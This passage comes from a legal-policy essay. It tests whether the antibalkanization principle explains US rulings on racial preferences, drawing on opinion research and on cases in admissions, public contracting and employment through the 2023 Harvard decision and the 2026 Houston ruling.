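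A justification may also change fewer minds in a national debate than in a campus memo. Stanford Magazine's *Justification Experiment* (2012) describes a survey that asked white Americans whether the law should require large companies to give a certain number of jobs to Black people. With no reason offered, 21 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent when the interviewer added that Black people were underrepresented in the company's workforce. That reason appealed only to the needs of the group receiving the jobs, while the successful memo also told white students what they would gain.

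White opinion about college admissions seems especially firm. In an experiment by the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Thomas Piazza, interviewers asked people their view of a racial policy and then argued against it. According to City Journal's *The New Politics of Race*, 44 percent abandoned their position on government spending for Black Americans, but only 20 percent abandoned their position on college affirmative action. The experiment measured resistance to argument. Changing a policy's form could still move people whom arguments do not, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that it would move many.

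### Mentioning affirmative action

Sniderman and Piazza's best-known experiment bears more directly on the antibalkanization claim. As described in Stanford Magazine's *Mere Mention Experiment* (2012), interviewers asked half the respondents what they thought of affirmative action and then what most Black people are like. The other half answered the same questions in reverse order. White respondents who had just discussed affirmative action were significantly more likely to call most Black people "lazy" and "irresponsible."

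Only the order of the questions differed, so the mention itself must have caused the change. This supports Mishkin's worry that a program that keeps race in people's minds also keeps hostility alive. It is less clear why the respondents answered as they did. Some may have briefly thought worse of Black people. Others may have said they opposed affirmative action and then described Black people in a way that justified that answer. Either effect could have worn off by the next day.

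The result also doesn't favor the law school over the college. The interviewers mentioned a policy without giving a number of points, and Michigan's law school mentioned its policy in writing. To avoid this effect, a university would have to say nothing about race at all, rather than just leave its weight unstated. That is closer to what colleges did when they stopped declaring whether they considered race than to the rule in *Grutter*.

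A larger body of work concerns stigma, the lower opinion people form of someone whom an affirmative action plan may have helped. Leslie, Mayer and Kravitz (2014), in *The Stigma of Affirmative Action*, combined 45 samples totaling 6,432 people. Most of the studies were laboratory experiments in which only some participants learned that a plan had played a part in a selection. In the rest, employees reported the extent to which their workplace had such a plan.

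The presence of a plan had a correlation of −0.27 with observers' ratings of its beneficiaries' competence and −0.28 with ratings of their warmth, where zero would mean that the plan made no difference. In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of that size means that the average rating is lower with a plan by a little more than half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect.

Warmth matters more here than competence. Someone can think a colleague underqualified without resenting them, but seeing a whole group as cold or ill-intentioned is close to what Powell feared. Leslie and colleagues attribute the low warmth ratings to competition. An affirmative action plan helps its beneficiaries compete for jobs, and people tend to assume bad intentions in those they compete with. Leslie and colleagues think that publicizing a beneficiary's qualifications removes doubts about competence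 but probably does nothing for warmth. If they are right about the cause, hiding the weight would reduce resentment only to the extent that it also hid the competition.

The warmth figure is also the less certain of the two. It comes from five samples with 686 people, and half of the individual studies that measured warmth found no significant effect. Most of this research is about jobs, not university places. Of the 23 studies of observers' reactions, 13 concerned plans for women only, and people may react differently to a racial preference.

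### What people assume about an unstated weight

Vagueness could backfire if people imagine something worse than the truth. Knight and Hebl report a finding by the psychologists Madeline Heilman and Steven Blader (2001) that people who get no details of an affirmative action plan often assume that it strongly favored the beneficiary and that the beneficiary is therefore unqualified. They also report that many Americans wrongly believe a typical plan consists mainly of quotas. On this evidence, a university that avoids numbers may leave much of the public thinking that it has a quota.

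Leslie and colleagues grouped the studies of observers by what participants knew about the plan's strength and calculated the effect on perceived competence for each set of studies.

| What participants knew | Correlation with perceived competence | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | −0.41 | −0.56 to −0.20 | 7 |
| Preference only between equally qualified candidates | −0.32 | −0.55 to −0.05 | 5 |
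| Strength not specified | −0.38 | −0.49 to −0.21 | 10 |

(All three figures are larger than the overall −0.27, so the comparison between them is more useful than their exact size.)

Leaving the strength of the preference unspecified did not noticeably protect the beneficiaries. The figure for unspecified plans (−0.38) is close to the figure for strong preferences (−0.41), but that does not show that participants assumed a strong preference. The figure for a tiebreak is also close, and chance could easily produce the differences among the three. If strength has little effect on stigma, unspecified plans would have similar results to strong ones whatever participants assumed.

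These results still count somewhat against the antibalkanization prediction. In the laboratory, an unspecified plan resembles a flexible review in one important respect, since people know that race or sex may have mattered but not how much. They judged the beneficiaries' competence about as harshly as people who knew the preference was strong. However, this comparison is between studies with different jobs, participants and beneficiaries, and it covers only competence, so it doesn't show whether leaving the weight unstated makes people less hostile.

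Whether publishing a weight calms people should depend on what they believed before. Let *h*(*w*) be the hostility people feel when they think the weight is *w*. Suppose the true weight is *t*, people assume *a* when nobody tells them, and seeing an official number adds hostility *v* of its own. Then publishing the weight reduces hostility only if

*h*(*a*) − *h*(*t*) > *v*.

For example, suppose hostility rises by one unit for each point of believed weight, and *v* is 5. If a college gives 20 points but the public believes it gives 30, publishing the figure lowers hostility from 30 to 25. If the public had believed it gave only 10, publishing would raise hostility from 10 to 25.

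Heilman and Blader's finding suggests that *a* is often high. Yet the mild phrases universities used, such as "tip the balance," could also have led people to guess far too low. A college could publish figures to correct rejected applicants who wrongly blame race, but they would also reveal how much the preference helped admitted minority applicants.

### Michigan after the point system

The Supreme Court upheld Michigan's 2006 ban on racial preferences in *Schuette v. Coalition to Defend Affirmative Action* (2014). Justice Kennedy's opinion suggested that voters could reasonably see racial preferences as a possible source of the resentment the country was trying to overcome.

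Donald Kinder and Samuel Weiss tested that account of the voters. According to Joshi's summary, they found that support for the ban came mainly from racial resentment rather than a wish for racial harmony, and that the ballot initiative worsened racial divisions in the state. In survey research, "racial resentment" means a set of general attitudes, such as the belief that Black Americans would do as well as white Americans if they tried harder, rather than anger about losing a particular place. People who hold these attitudes might vote against any preference they had heard of, whether or not it used a number.

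Scholars disagree sharply about how much prejudice explains opposition to affirmative action. A National Academies volume quotes the psychologist David Sears and colleagues, who find racism widespread and still influential. It contrasts them with Sniderman and Edward Carmines, whose survey experiments on affirmative action led them to reject prejudice as the explanation. Kravitz and Klineberg's results suggest that each side could be right about different plans. Prejudice and political outlook best predicted opinions of plans of intermediate strength, while self-interest mattered more as plans became stronger.

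The vote is poor evidence about the effect of visibility. Michigan had just been through six years of litigation over its point system, so voters may have been reacting to the old program, the new one or the publicity.

### Resentment among minority groups

Antibalkanization is supposed to take every racial group's estrangement into account, but the research mostly measures white reactions. All of Knight and Hebl's participants were white. *When Race Matters and When It Doesn't* observes that most studies of racial priming, which test how racial cues change political opinions, leave out Black opinion. Kravitz and colleagues compared racial groups and found that a plan's strength and expected consequences affected the groups' attitudes differently, so results from white respondents can't be assumed to hold for other groups.

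The evidence is better on how beneficiaries see themselves. Leslie and colleagues pooled studies of people targeted by affirmative action plans. The presence of a plan correlated at 0.26 with feeling stereotyped by others, −0.22 with confidence in their own competence and −0.19 with measured performance. A preference can thus estrange people it admits. Some of the studies were of men and white people, and the loss of confidence was not significantly smaller among groups that do not usually face negative stereotypes than among groups that do.

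Yet withdrawing or concealing help can also alienate people. Joshi describes a brief in which student intervenors in *Grutter* argued that universities breed "understandable anger and resentment" when they favor the children of alumni and the rich but deny places to most young people in the state. Joshi adds that playing down race may alienate minorities because it avoids acknowledging racism. These are arguments rather than measurements, but researchers could measure whether Black, Hispanic, Native American and Asian American applicants trust a college more when it states how it uses race or when it leaves this vague.

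### An experiment on visibility alone

To isolate visibility, researchers would have to hold the size of the preference and the method of selection constant and change only what people learn. They could invent a college and show every participant the same applicants. Each participant would then read one of eight descriptions, formed by combining three choices:

- the preference is small or large;
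- the college adds a fixed bonus, or readers judge each file as a whole;
- the college publishes the weight, or says only that race was one factor.

For the flexible review, the published weight would be an estimate of how many minority applicants the college would have admitted without considering race. The researchers would choose the files so that the fixed bonus and the flexible review admitted the same people at each size. Any difference between the two would then come from the method, and any difference between published and unpublished versions from disclosure.

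Participants would guess the weight, rate the warmth of each racial group and say whether the college had treated applicants fairly. They would also divide a small sum of real money between two strangers, one of them from the preferred group, because people may act on hostility they deny feeling. A month later, the researchers could reveal the weight to half of those who had not known it. This would imitate a leak or a lawsuit and test whether late discovery causes more anger than early disclosure.

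The study would have to be much larger than Knight and Hebl's. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, with an 80 percent chance of success, takes about 400 people on each side of a comparison. Testing the effect of disclosure separately among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian American participants would therefore take about 3,200 people.

Some people will hide their anger from an interviewer. Stanford Magazine's *List Experiment* (2012) describes a way to measure it without asking them to reveal it. One group hears three irritating things, such as the federal gasoline tax, and says how many of them are upsetting, without saying which. Another group hears the same list with Black leaders asking for affirmative action added to it. The difference between the average answers estimates how many people the added item upsets. The method protects privacy but is much less precise.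 With about 150 people in each group, as in that survey, and answers that typically vary by one item, the margin of error is about plus or minus 23 percentage points. Even with 3,200 people, the method's estimate of the effect of disclosure would have a margin of about 14 points, so the method could serve only as a check on the direct questions.

The antibalkanization prediction would have direct support if publishing the weight made white participants more hostile when the size of the preference and the method stayed the same. If hostility depended only on the size, the Court struck down the wrong Michigan program, at least on antibalkanization grounds. The result would be hardest to use if publishing the weight angered white participants but reassured everyone else. Applying antibalkanization would then require a judgment about whose estrangement matters more, which the experiment could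 not provide.

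## Numerical preferences in public contracting and employment as a test

The Supreme Court's objection to fixed racial weights came from cases about universities. In public contracting, governments openly used numerical racial preferences for decades, and courts often allowed them. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, an essay on whether US law allows programmers to correct biased software, use this contrast to challenge antibalkanization. They accept that the rule against fixed weights in admissions may have reduced resentment by keeping applicants from learning whether race had hurt them, but they doubt that antibalkanization explains why governments could set open racial targets for contracts.

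### What a losing bidder can see

An agency that uses a price adjustment treats a minority-owned firm's bid as lower than it is when comparing bids. A set-aside lets only certain firms compete for a contract or part of one. An agency with a percentage goal aims to spend a stated share of its money with minority-owned firms, often by telling main contractors to give those firms that share of the work.

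Suppose a city wants to repave a road and takes 10 percent off minority-owned firms' bids when it compares prices.

| Bidder | Actual bid | Bid used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ash (white-owned) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Birch (white-owned) | $1,020,000 | $1,020,000 |
| Cedar (minority-owned) | $1,060,000 | $954,000 |

Cedar wins, and the city pays it the full $1,060,000. Because of the adjustment, taxpayers pay $60,000 more and Ash loses the contract. If the lowest rival bid is *a*, a minority-owned firm wins with any bid *b* for which 0.9*b* < *a*, so it can charge up to about 11 percent more than its cheapest competitor.

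Birch also bid less than Cedar, but it would have lost to Ash without the adjustment. The city therefore displaced only Ash, and anyone who sees the bids can tell. An applicant rejected by Michigan's law school could not have known whether the school's preference had displaced them. If visible preferences are the ones that divide people, this one should be among the most divisive.

### Richmond's 30 percent

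The leading case on such preferences is the US Supreme Court's *Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co* (1989). In 1983 the city of Richmond, Virginia, began requiring main contractors on its building projects to pass at least 30 percent of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. According to the Court, the J. A. Croson Company then submitted the only bid, $126,530, to install toilets and urinals at the city jail. The fixtures made up three-quarters of the price, so Croson decided it had to buy them through a minority-owned supplier.

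The one local supplier that showed interest had trouble getting a price. One wholesaler refused to give it a quotation, and a manufacturer's agent wanted at least 30 days to check its credit. The supplier eventually quoted Croson a price 7 percent above the market price. Croson requested a waiver and, failing that, a higher contract price. The city refused both and decided to rebid the contract, and Croson sued.

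The Court ruled against the city, 6 to 3, and a majority agreed for the first time that strict scrutiny applies to every racial preference by a state or city. Justice O'Connor wrote that Richmond lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for concluding that it needed a racial remedy. Discrimination by society at large was not enough, because nobody could say how large a remedy it would justify or when that remedy should end. A city had to identify discrimination in its own market, though the city did not have to be the one discriminating. O'Connor thought it could also act if it had become a "passive participant" by spending public money in a local industry that excluded minority firms.

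Richmond's main statistic was that about half its residents were Black, while minority-owned firms had received 0.67 percent of its prime construction contracts. O'Connor answered that most residents are not qualified to do construction work. She said the city should have compared the contract figure with the number of minority-owned firms that were qualified, which it did not know.

Governments responded by commissioning disparity studies, which make this comparison. The usual measure is

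disparity index = 100 × (minority-owned firms' share of contract money) ÷ (their share of qualified, willing firms).

The disparity index is 100 when minority-owned firms' share of contract money equals their share of qualified firms. If they are 20 percent of the qualified pavers and receive 8 percent of the paving money, the index is 40.

In the Richmond case, the index depends heavily on which figures are compared. Measured against the city's population, it is about 1. An opponent of the plan told the council that only 4.7 percent of American construction firms were minority-owned, and using that share instead raises the index to 14. But the city manager had put minority firms' overall participation in city contracts at 7 to 8 percent. Measured against the same 4.7 percent, that gives an index of about 150 to 170, which suggests no shortfall. None of these indexes is the right one, since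 a national share is weak evidence about Richmond, but they explain why O'Connor did not trust the city's comparison.

Even a sound index shows only that a gap exists, not what caused it. Minority-owned firms might be newer or smaller than their competitors, so researchers often use regressions to rule out other causes and include testimony about discrimination.

### Federal programs and the Rothe cases

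*Croson* left open how strictly courts should review the federal government's racial classifications. In *Adarand Constructors v. Peña*, as FindLaw recounts, a Colorado highway builder submitted the low bid for part of a federal road project but lost to a firm certified as disadvantaged. The main contractor would receive extra money for hiring such a firm. The US Supreme Court (1995) held that strict scrutiny applies to every racial classification by any level of government. It sent the case back without deciding whether the program met that test.

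Lower courts then had to judge the evidence, and two cases that a company called Rothe Development brought against the Defense Department show how differently they could do so. In 2008 the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, struck down a department program that included a price adjustment. Ho and Xiang stress that the judges ruled this way because they found the disparity studies behind the program too weak, not because they objected to treating bids differently by race. The judges also disclaimed any general rule about such studies.

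In 2016 another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a Small Business Administration program for "socially disadvantaged" business owners. Its regulations presumed that members of five racial groups were disadvantaged, but the statute defined the term as having suffered racial or ethnic prejudice or cultural bias, which could happen to someone of any race. Because of this wording, the court concluded that the statute contained no racial classification and reviewed it under a far more lenient standard. This is racial indirection in Joshi's sense.

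### The same test for algorithms

Ho and Xiang propose that courts use the contracting test when a government corrects an algorithm for racial bias. They think admissions law is a bad model for software, because any preference in a computer model is a number, and a ban on numerical preferences would prevent the correction. Under their approach, an agency would estimate how much of a racial gap its own conduct had caused, and then correct for that amount.

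Suppose a city uses a model to rank applications for small-business grants, and minority applicants score 20 points lower on average. Analysts trace 8 of those points to biased ratings by the city's former grant officers, which the model learned to imitate. The city could add 8 points to minority applicants' scores, but not the full 20. Ho and Xiang apply the same reasoning to the 20-point bonus at Michigan's college, which might have been defensible if the university had shown that its own past practices, such as favoring the children of alumni, had lowered minority applicants' scores by 20 points on average.

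This approach specifies how large a programmer's correction should be, which most technical definitions of fairness do not. It also makes openness a legal advantage, because a judge cannot compare a correction with the evidence unless somebody states its size. Its main weakness, as Ho and Xiang acknowledge, is that much unfairness cannot be traced to a single responsible party. An agency that trains a hiring model on a private company's records may copy that company's bias without being legally responsible for it. An agency with no record of discrimination might have to launch a model that its own tests had shown to be biased.

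### Quotas and test scores in employment

Employers have also used explicit numerical preferences. In 1974 Kaiser Aluminum and the steelworkers' union agreed to reserve half the places in a training program for Black workers. At Kaiser's plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, only 5 of 273 skilled craftworkers were Black, while the area's workforce was 39 percent Black. The plan was to end when the Black share of the plant's craftworkers matched the Black share of the area's workforce. Brian Weber, a white worker with more seniority than some of the Black trainees, sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the plan, a year after Justice Powell had cast the deciding vote against 16 reserved seats at Davis.

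*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) concerned a public employer and a more flexible plan. Santa Clara County, California, had never employed a woman in any of the 238 skilled craft jobs at its transportation agency. It promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75 in an interview to her 73. The Court approved, noting that the agency had reserved no jobs and had treated sex as one factor among several. In both cases, the Court asked whether the plan addressed a "manifest imbalance" in the workforce without unnecessarily trampling on other workers' interests, and it did not require the employer to admit past discrimination.

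These decisions interpret a statute, so they do not establish what equal protection allows. But they weaken the claim that the justices of the period found every visible quota intolerable, since the Court upheld the plan in Weber even though Weber knew exactly how many places were closed to him.

Congress was less tolerant of adjusted test scores. In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers, used the General Aptitude Test Battery. The agency compared each person's score only with the scores of others in the same racial group, a practice called race-norming. If a raw score of 300 was higher than the scores of 70 percent of Black test-takers but only 40 percent of white ones, a Black applicant with that score received a 70 and a white applicant received a 40.

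The Justice Department objected in 1986 to adjusting the test's scores by race. In 1989, a National Academy of Sciences committee that had studied the test recommended keeping some adjustment. The test predicted job performance only modestly, so it screened out many people who would have done well, including a disproportionate share of minority applicants. Congress banned the practice anyway in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. According to *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent 2020), an employer may not adjust scores or use different cutoffs by race, even for a good business reason or as part of an otherwise valid affirmative action plan. A federal appeals court in Chicago concluded that adding ten points to every Black candidate's score would break this law.

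Race-norming resembles the imagined college that secretly adds 20 points, because the adjustment was hidden in a conversion table. Congress eventually banned it, which gives some support to the view that people react badly when they discover a hidden preference. But the ban also fits anticlassification, since it covered any change to a score because of race, open or secret. The same act left lawful affirmative action plans in place, so an employer could still reserve training places, as Kaiser had, but could not adjust a score because of race, a combination that neither principle obviously recommends.

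The ban would also limit Ho and Xiang's proposal if a hiring algorithm counts as an "employment related test," which Bent treats as an open question. An employer then could not adjust the algorithm's scores by race, no matter how strong the evidence of past discrimination.

### Whether antibalkanization survives the objection

*Croson* contains some of the best-known warnings about racial division. Writing for four justices, O'Connor warned that racial classifications not strictly reserved for remedies may "lead to a politics of racial hostility," a phrase she later quoted in the law school case. Justice Kennedy feared that Richmond's ordinance would cause "corrosive animosities." These concerns help explain why the Court struck down a contracting preference, but Ho and Xiang ask why courts allowed others.

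In a less famous passage, O'Connor wrote that proper findings of discrimination "serve to assure all citizens" that unequal treatment is temporary and serves equality. On this view, a city could reassure the firms that lost contracts by proving that there was discrimination to remedy. A university seeking diversity had no comparable wrong to cite, so it had to limit resentment instead by not stating how much weight it gave to race.

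This makes antibalkanization consistent with openly numerical preferences, but only if proof of past discrimination reduces resentment, and the evidence for that is poor. In Knight and Hebl's experiment, the white students responded best to a memo that described benefits for everyone, not to one that stressed only past barriers. The firm that loses a contract is also usually not the firm that discriminated, so a bidder might reasonably take a disparity study as an accusation. Justice John Paul Stevens observed in *Croson* that Richmond's plan burdened white contractors equally, whether or not they had discriminated.

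Losing a contract may also hurt less than losing a college place, because a company can bid again next month and nobody has judged its owner's character. Far more families apply to colleges than bid on road contracts, so a price adjustment angers fewer people, which could explain why contracting preferences attracted less public attention. But the people it does anger know exactly what they lost, and the loss can be serious for a small firm. Two landscaping companies that sued Houston in 2023, with about 50 employees between them, earned roughly 90 percent of their revenue from local governments.

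The objection also rests on fewer decisions than it seems to. The Supreme Court has not upheld any racial preferences in contracting since it began applying strict scrutiny to them. Several appeals courts upheld the federal transportation program in the 2000s, but antibalkanization is supposed to describe the views of other judges.

Powell's record is harder to dismiss, because he introduced the admissions rule but accepted an open percentage when he believed it was a remedy. In *Fullilove v. Klutznick* (1980), he voted with the majority to uphold a federal law that directed 10 percent of certain building grants to minority-owned firms. Two years earlier, he had called the denial of individualized consideration the principal evil of the Davis program. In *Fullilove*, he relied on Congress's findings of discrimination and on the law's provision for waivers.

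Antibalkanization therefore cannot be a general rule against visible racial numbers. Its defenders have to say that people will accept a visible number if the reason is good enough. That is plausible, but it makes the principle much harder to test, because almost any ruling would fit it if judges may decide case by case which reasons the public will accept.

### Whether anticlassification does better

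Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed with the result in *Croson*, would have allowed a city to favor the particular firms it had discriminated against. He argued that a city that had identified those firms would not need to use race, because it would be compensating victims rather than a racial group. He would have allowed states to use a racial remedy only when they needed it to end their own unlawful racial classification, for example by raising the pay of Black employees whom an agency had underpaid. His position is consistent, but under it, nearly all the programs that lower courts upheld would be unconstitutional.

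The milder version of anticlassification, on which the wrong is failing to treat people as individuals, also fails this test. A 10 percent price adjustment gives every certified firm the same advantage, just as Michigan's 20 points did for eligible applicants. The *Croson* majority raised this concern. It called programs with proper waivers "less problematic" because they treat candidates individually, and it complained that Richmond never asked whether a particular firm had suffered discrimination, so a successful minority entrepreneur from anywhere in the country could claim the preference. But the courts that later accepted price adjustments and goals did not generally require each firm to prove its own injury.

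A numerical preference can be defended as a remedy that undoes an earlier racial classification, but only for firms the city actually excluded. If a city had steered a tenth of its work away from Black builders, steering a tenth back would restore what they would have earned. This defense does not cover a firm that opened last year, or the Aleuts whom Richmond included in its plan although, as O'Connor remarked, the city may never have had an Aleut resident.

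The purpose of a program explains the contrast with admissions better than either principle does. A fixed racial weight was poorly suited to the broad diversity that Powell accepted. A remedy, however, has to match an injury, and a court can check the match only if both can be measured. This reading accounts for Powell's votes in 1978 and 1980.

A difference in purpose does not explain the Michigan cases, because the college and the law school had the same purpose and the Court still distinguished between a stated weight and an unstated one. The contracting cases therefore count against antibalkanization as a theory of all racial preferences, but it could still explain why diversity programs had to take one form and not another. Ho and Xiang's objection weakens milder anticlassification to about the same extent.

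### Contracting law since 2023

Courts have become much less willing to accept these preferences since the Supreme Court's Harvard decision in June 2023. The following month, in *Ultima Services v. Department of Agriculture*, a federal judge in Tennessee struck down the racial presumption in the Small Business Administration program that had survived the second Rothe case. A Texas judge rejected a similar presumption at the Minority Business Development Agency in 2024.

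The next challenge was to the transportation program. According to ACRA's *DOT Issues Interim Final Rule on DBE ACDBE Programs*, Congress created it in 1983 to direct at least 10 percent of federal transportation infrastructure money to firms with disadvantaged owners. The program presumed that women and members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged unless someone showed otherwise, while other owners had to prove it. In September 2024, a Kentucky judge ruled in *Mid-America Milling v. Department of Transportation* that these presumptions were probably unconstitutional. The order protected only the two companies that had sued, so the department had states drop their goals from any contract on which either company intended to bid.

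In May 2025 the department joined the companies in asking the court to declare the presumptions unlawful. Before the court ruled, the US Department of Transportation's *Disadvantaged Business Enterprise Program and Disadvantaged Business Enterprise in Airport Concessions Program* (2025), a rule that took effect on October 3, ended the presumptions. Every owner now has to show disadvantage individually. Greenberg Traurig's *US DOT Announces Changes to DBE Program* (2025) describes the required showing as evidence that the award would redress the economic effects of actual past discrimination. Certifying agencies had to reassess every firm already in the program, and states could set no new contract goals until the reassessment was complete.

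The rule mixes the two principles. Its legal argument is that government may not presume disadvantage from race, but its introduction also says that nondiscrimination requirements "establish the conditions for national harmony and unity." It keeps individual review but removes race from it, as the milder anticlassification view would recommend if nobody needed to consider race at all. The department also stopped requiring states to collect the race and sex of bidding firms' owners, which makes race less visible but will also make future disparity studies harder.

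Houston's program lasted until July 2026. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law & Order of Permanent Injunction* (2026) reports that the city had raised its goal for minority-owned subcontractors on services such as landscaping from 11 to 19 percent. On a $1.3 million contract, like the one held by one of the landscaping companies that sued, the required share would rise from $143,000 to $247,000. The landscapers had to hire subcontractors to meet the goal, although a minority-owned main contractor could meet it with its own workers.

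Houston had the kind of evidence that Richmond lacked, a 2024 disparity study that found large gaps between minority-owned firms and others. But the city's expert conceded that the study had identified no specific act of discrimination by the city. According to JURIST's *US federal judge strikes down Houston's race-based contracting program* (2026), the judge held that under the Harvard decision a government may use race only to remedy specific past discrimination. *Croson* had allowed judges to infer exclusion from a large enough gap between the number of qualified minority-owned firms and the number hired. The judge also ruled, according to the National Law Review, that remedying discrimination across an industry or region was not enough. If other courts agree, agencies will have much less room to correct algorithms as Ho and Xiang propose, because they would need proof of particular violations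 as well as an estimate of the gap those violations caused.

The day after the ruling, the city attorney was considering an appeal, according to ABC13 Houston's *Federal judge says Houston can't consider race when awarding contracts* (2026). The surrounding county continued to defend its own program, according to the Harris County Attorney's Office's *Harris County Attorney Kamin Defends County Program for Minority Businesses* (2026). Curran and Bell (2026), in *Builders need to be prepared for uneven state, federal DBE rules*, advise contractors that some states are resisting as the federal government cuts back its programs.

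This decline weakens Ho and Xiang's objection as a description of current law, since fewer open preferences are left to explain. It does little to support antibalkanization, because any account of the earlier period has to explain why courts allowed those preferences while requiring individualized consideration in admissions. Judges have objected to contracting programs for their weak evidence, arbitrary racial categories and lack of an end date, not because the numbers were too visible. A program with no published number could have the same faults.

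The Houston case included a switch like Michigan's. The Midtown Management District, a local body that the landscapers also sued, used to give minority-owned firms up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. In 2025 it dropped the points and began to consider minority ownership as an unstated part of a firm's "organizational qualifications." The judge noted that Midtown still did not tell bidders how it scored them, and barred it from using race despite the change.

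## What the 2023 Harvard decision left of each justification

In June 2023, the Supreme Court held in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had violated equal protection by considering race in admissions. (Harvard is private, but the justices applied the same standard to it through Title VI.) Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, ruled against the universities even though the trial judges in both cases had found that they followed the 2003 rule. Like Michigan's law school, both universities had read each file as a whole and treated race as one factor among many, without awarding points for it.

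### Why holistic review failed

Roberts first objected to the universities' goals, which for Harvard included training future leaders and producing new knowledge through diverse outlooks. He called such goals commendable but doubted that a judge could ever tell whether a university had met them. When an employer has discriminated, by contrast, a court can ask whether a racial remedy gives the victims what they would have had without the discrimination. He also thought the universities' racial categories were badly suited to their goals. The universities would apparently prefer a class with 15 percent of its students from Mexico to one with 10 percent from several Latin American countries, because the first has more Hispanic students.

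Universities could not meet the demand for measurable goals without aiming at a number, which earlier cases had forbidden. To Roberts, Harvard's admissions also looked like racial balancing, because Black students had made up between 10.0 and 11.7 percent of those admitted to ten successive classes. Harvard thus lost in one opinion on both grounds Joshi had feared, vagueness and too much reliance on race.

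Roberts's next objection was that race may never count against anyone. "College admissions are zero-sum," he wrote, so a benefit for some applicants is a burden on the rest. An appeals court had found that Harvard's use of race reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1 percent. This objection goes much further than the 2003 rule, under which O'Connor would have asked whether the burden on other applicants was excessive. For Roberts, any burden was enough. Any preference that changes who gets in will burden someone, so Powell's distinction between a plus factor and a reserved seat no longer matters.

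Roberts also thought that a university that gives credit for race itself must assume that students of one race "think alike." The universities had argued instead that a mixed class teaches students how much people of the same race differ. Roberts answered that they were then valuing "race for race's sake." Finally, he objected that neither program had an end date. In a concurring opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh treated O'Connor's 25 years as a real limit and noted that the next students to apply would graduate in 2028.

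Under a strict anticlassification view, classifying by race is always wrong, so it makes no difference whether the goal is measurable or the program temporary. Justice Thomas argued for that position in his concurrence, but Roberts kept strict scrutiny and named two purposes outside education that the Court had accepted. These were remedying specific, identified violations of the law and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. The prison example is odd for antibalkanization, because there the fear of racial conflict is a reason to sort people by race openly.

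### Individual treatment without race

O'Connor had held that a university treats applicants as individuals if it uses race flexibly. Roberts wrote that a university must treat a student "based on his or her experiences as an individual" and not on the basis of race. The older rule against treating people *simply* as members of a race had left some room for considering race, but Roberts's version leaves none.

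An admissions reader could once form a judgment *g*(*x*, race), where *x* is everything in the file except race. The Court now allows only *g*(*x*). But *x* includes the essays, and Roberts wrote that universities may still consider an applicant's account of how race affected his or her life, "be it through discrimination, inspiration ..." Any credit must be for a personal quality, such as, in his example, the courage and determination of a student who overcame discrimination. So two applicants with the same *x* should get the same decision, whatever racial boxes they ticked.

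If Robin, the Black applicant from Michigan, ticks the box for race and writes about a chess tournament, Robin gets no credit for race. If Robin instead describes organizing classmates after a counselor steered Black students away from advanced physics, an admissions reader may credit the initiative. Dale, who is white, could earn the same credit for a comparable effort, including one in which being white mattered.

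This comes closer than the 2003 rule to Eidelson's idea of respect, because the credit depends on what a person chose to do. It is also narrower, because a committee can now take race into account in this way only if the applicant raises the subject. Eidelson's graduate committee needed to know applicants' race to judge how much initiative their records showed. After 2023, an applicant who would rather write about another subject, such as chess, has to change the essay or give up the credit.

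Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, called the exception an attempt to put "lipstick on a pig." She thought the majority had already removed the reasons a university might have for considering race. Roberts had the opposite worry, and warned universities not to use essays to rebuild the system the Court had just struck down.

Nobody can easily check whether admissions readers are rewarding the qualities an essay shows or the applicant's race. A reader who admires an applicant's initiative and one who just wants more Black students may both write "impressive essay" in the file. The decision's exception for essays about race therefore brings back an unstated weight for race, now through the essay. A defender of antibalkanization may welcome the exception, since race comes up only where an applicant chose to mention it. But rejected applicants can suspect a hidden preference as easily as before,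 and that preference would now be illegal.

### Appeals to division

Resentment plays little part in Roberts's reasoning. He quoted O'Connor's opinion in the North Carolina redistricting case for its objection to grouping people who share little "but the color of their skin," and gave little weight to her warning about competing racial factions.

Thomas, the justice most committed to anticlassification, made the clearest appeal to social peace. He wrote that affirmative action "highlights our racial differences with pernicious effect," and pointed to separate housing and graduation ceremonies for different races on many campuses. He thought race-neutral policies could bring "the same benefits of racial harmony and equality" without the strife. But the campus practices are weak evidence against admissions preferences, because colleges could hold separate ceremonies whether or not they considered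 race in admissions. Thomas also went further than O'Connor, who had concluded that race should be inconspicuous, by concluding that universities should not use it at all.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented in the North Carolina case, predicted the opposite. Ignoring race "just makes it matter more," she wrote, and racism would now take longer to disappear. Thomas and Jackson disagreed about cause and effect, and neither had data comparing resentment under the two kinds of policy that could settle the question.

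The Court left one antibalkanization argument undecided. The federal government had said that the armed forces needed a diverse officer corps, and that they had learned this from the racial conflict of the Vietnam years, when their officers were overwhelmingly white. In a footnote, Roberts declined to rule on the military academies because their interests might be distinct. A federal judge upheld the Naval Academy's use of race in December 2024, but the academy abandoned the practice early in 2025, before an appeals court ruled.

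### What scholars think the Court banned

Most scholars would place the decision closer to anticlassification, though they disagree about what that means. In *The Trouble with Classifications*, Huq (2024) discusses rules under which a court defines a category of forbidden terms and then looks for one of them in a law's text. Huq writes that these rules now dominate equal protection and several other fields. The Court praises them as common sense and as a check on judges' discretion, but Huq disputes that they are simple or transparent.

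Huq's *The Trouble with Classifications* lists balkanization and injury to dignity among the harms that might justify an anticlassification rule, because a classification sends a message. Antibalkanization could then be a reason for anticlassification rather than an alternative to it. A judge might decide that crude preferences divide people, that courts can't reliably tell crude preferences from careful ones, and that banning them all is safer. Thomas's remarks about harmony fit this reasoning well. But the reasoning gives up what made antibalkanization distinctive for Powell and O'Connor, who believed that courts could tell the difference.

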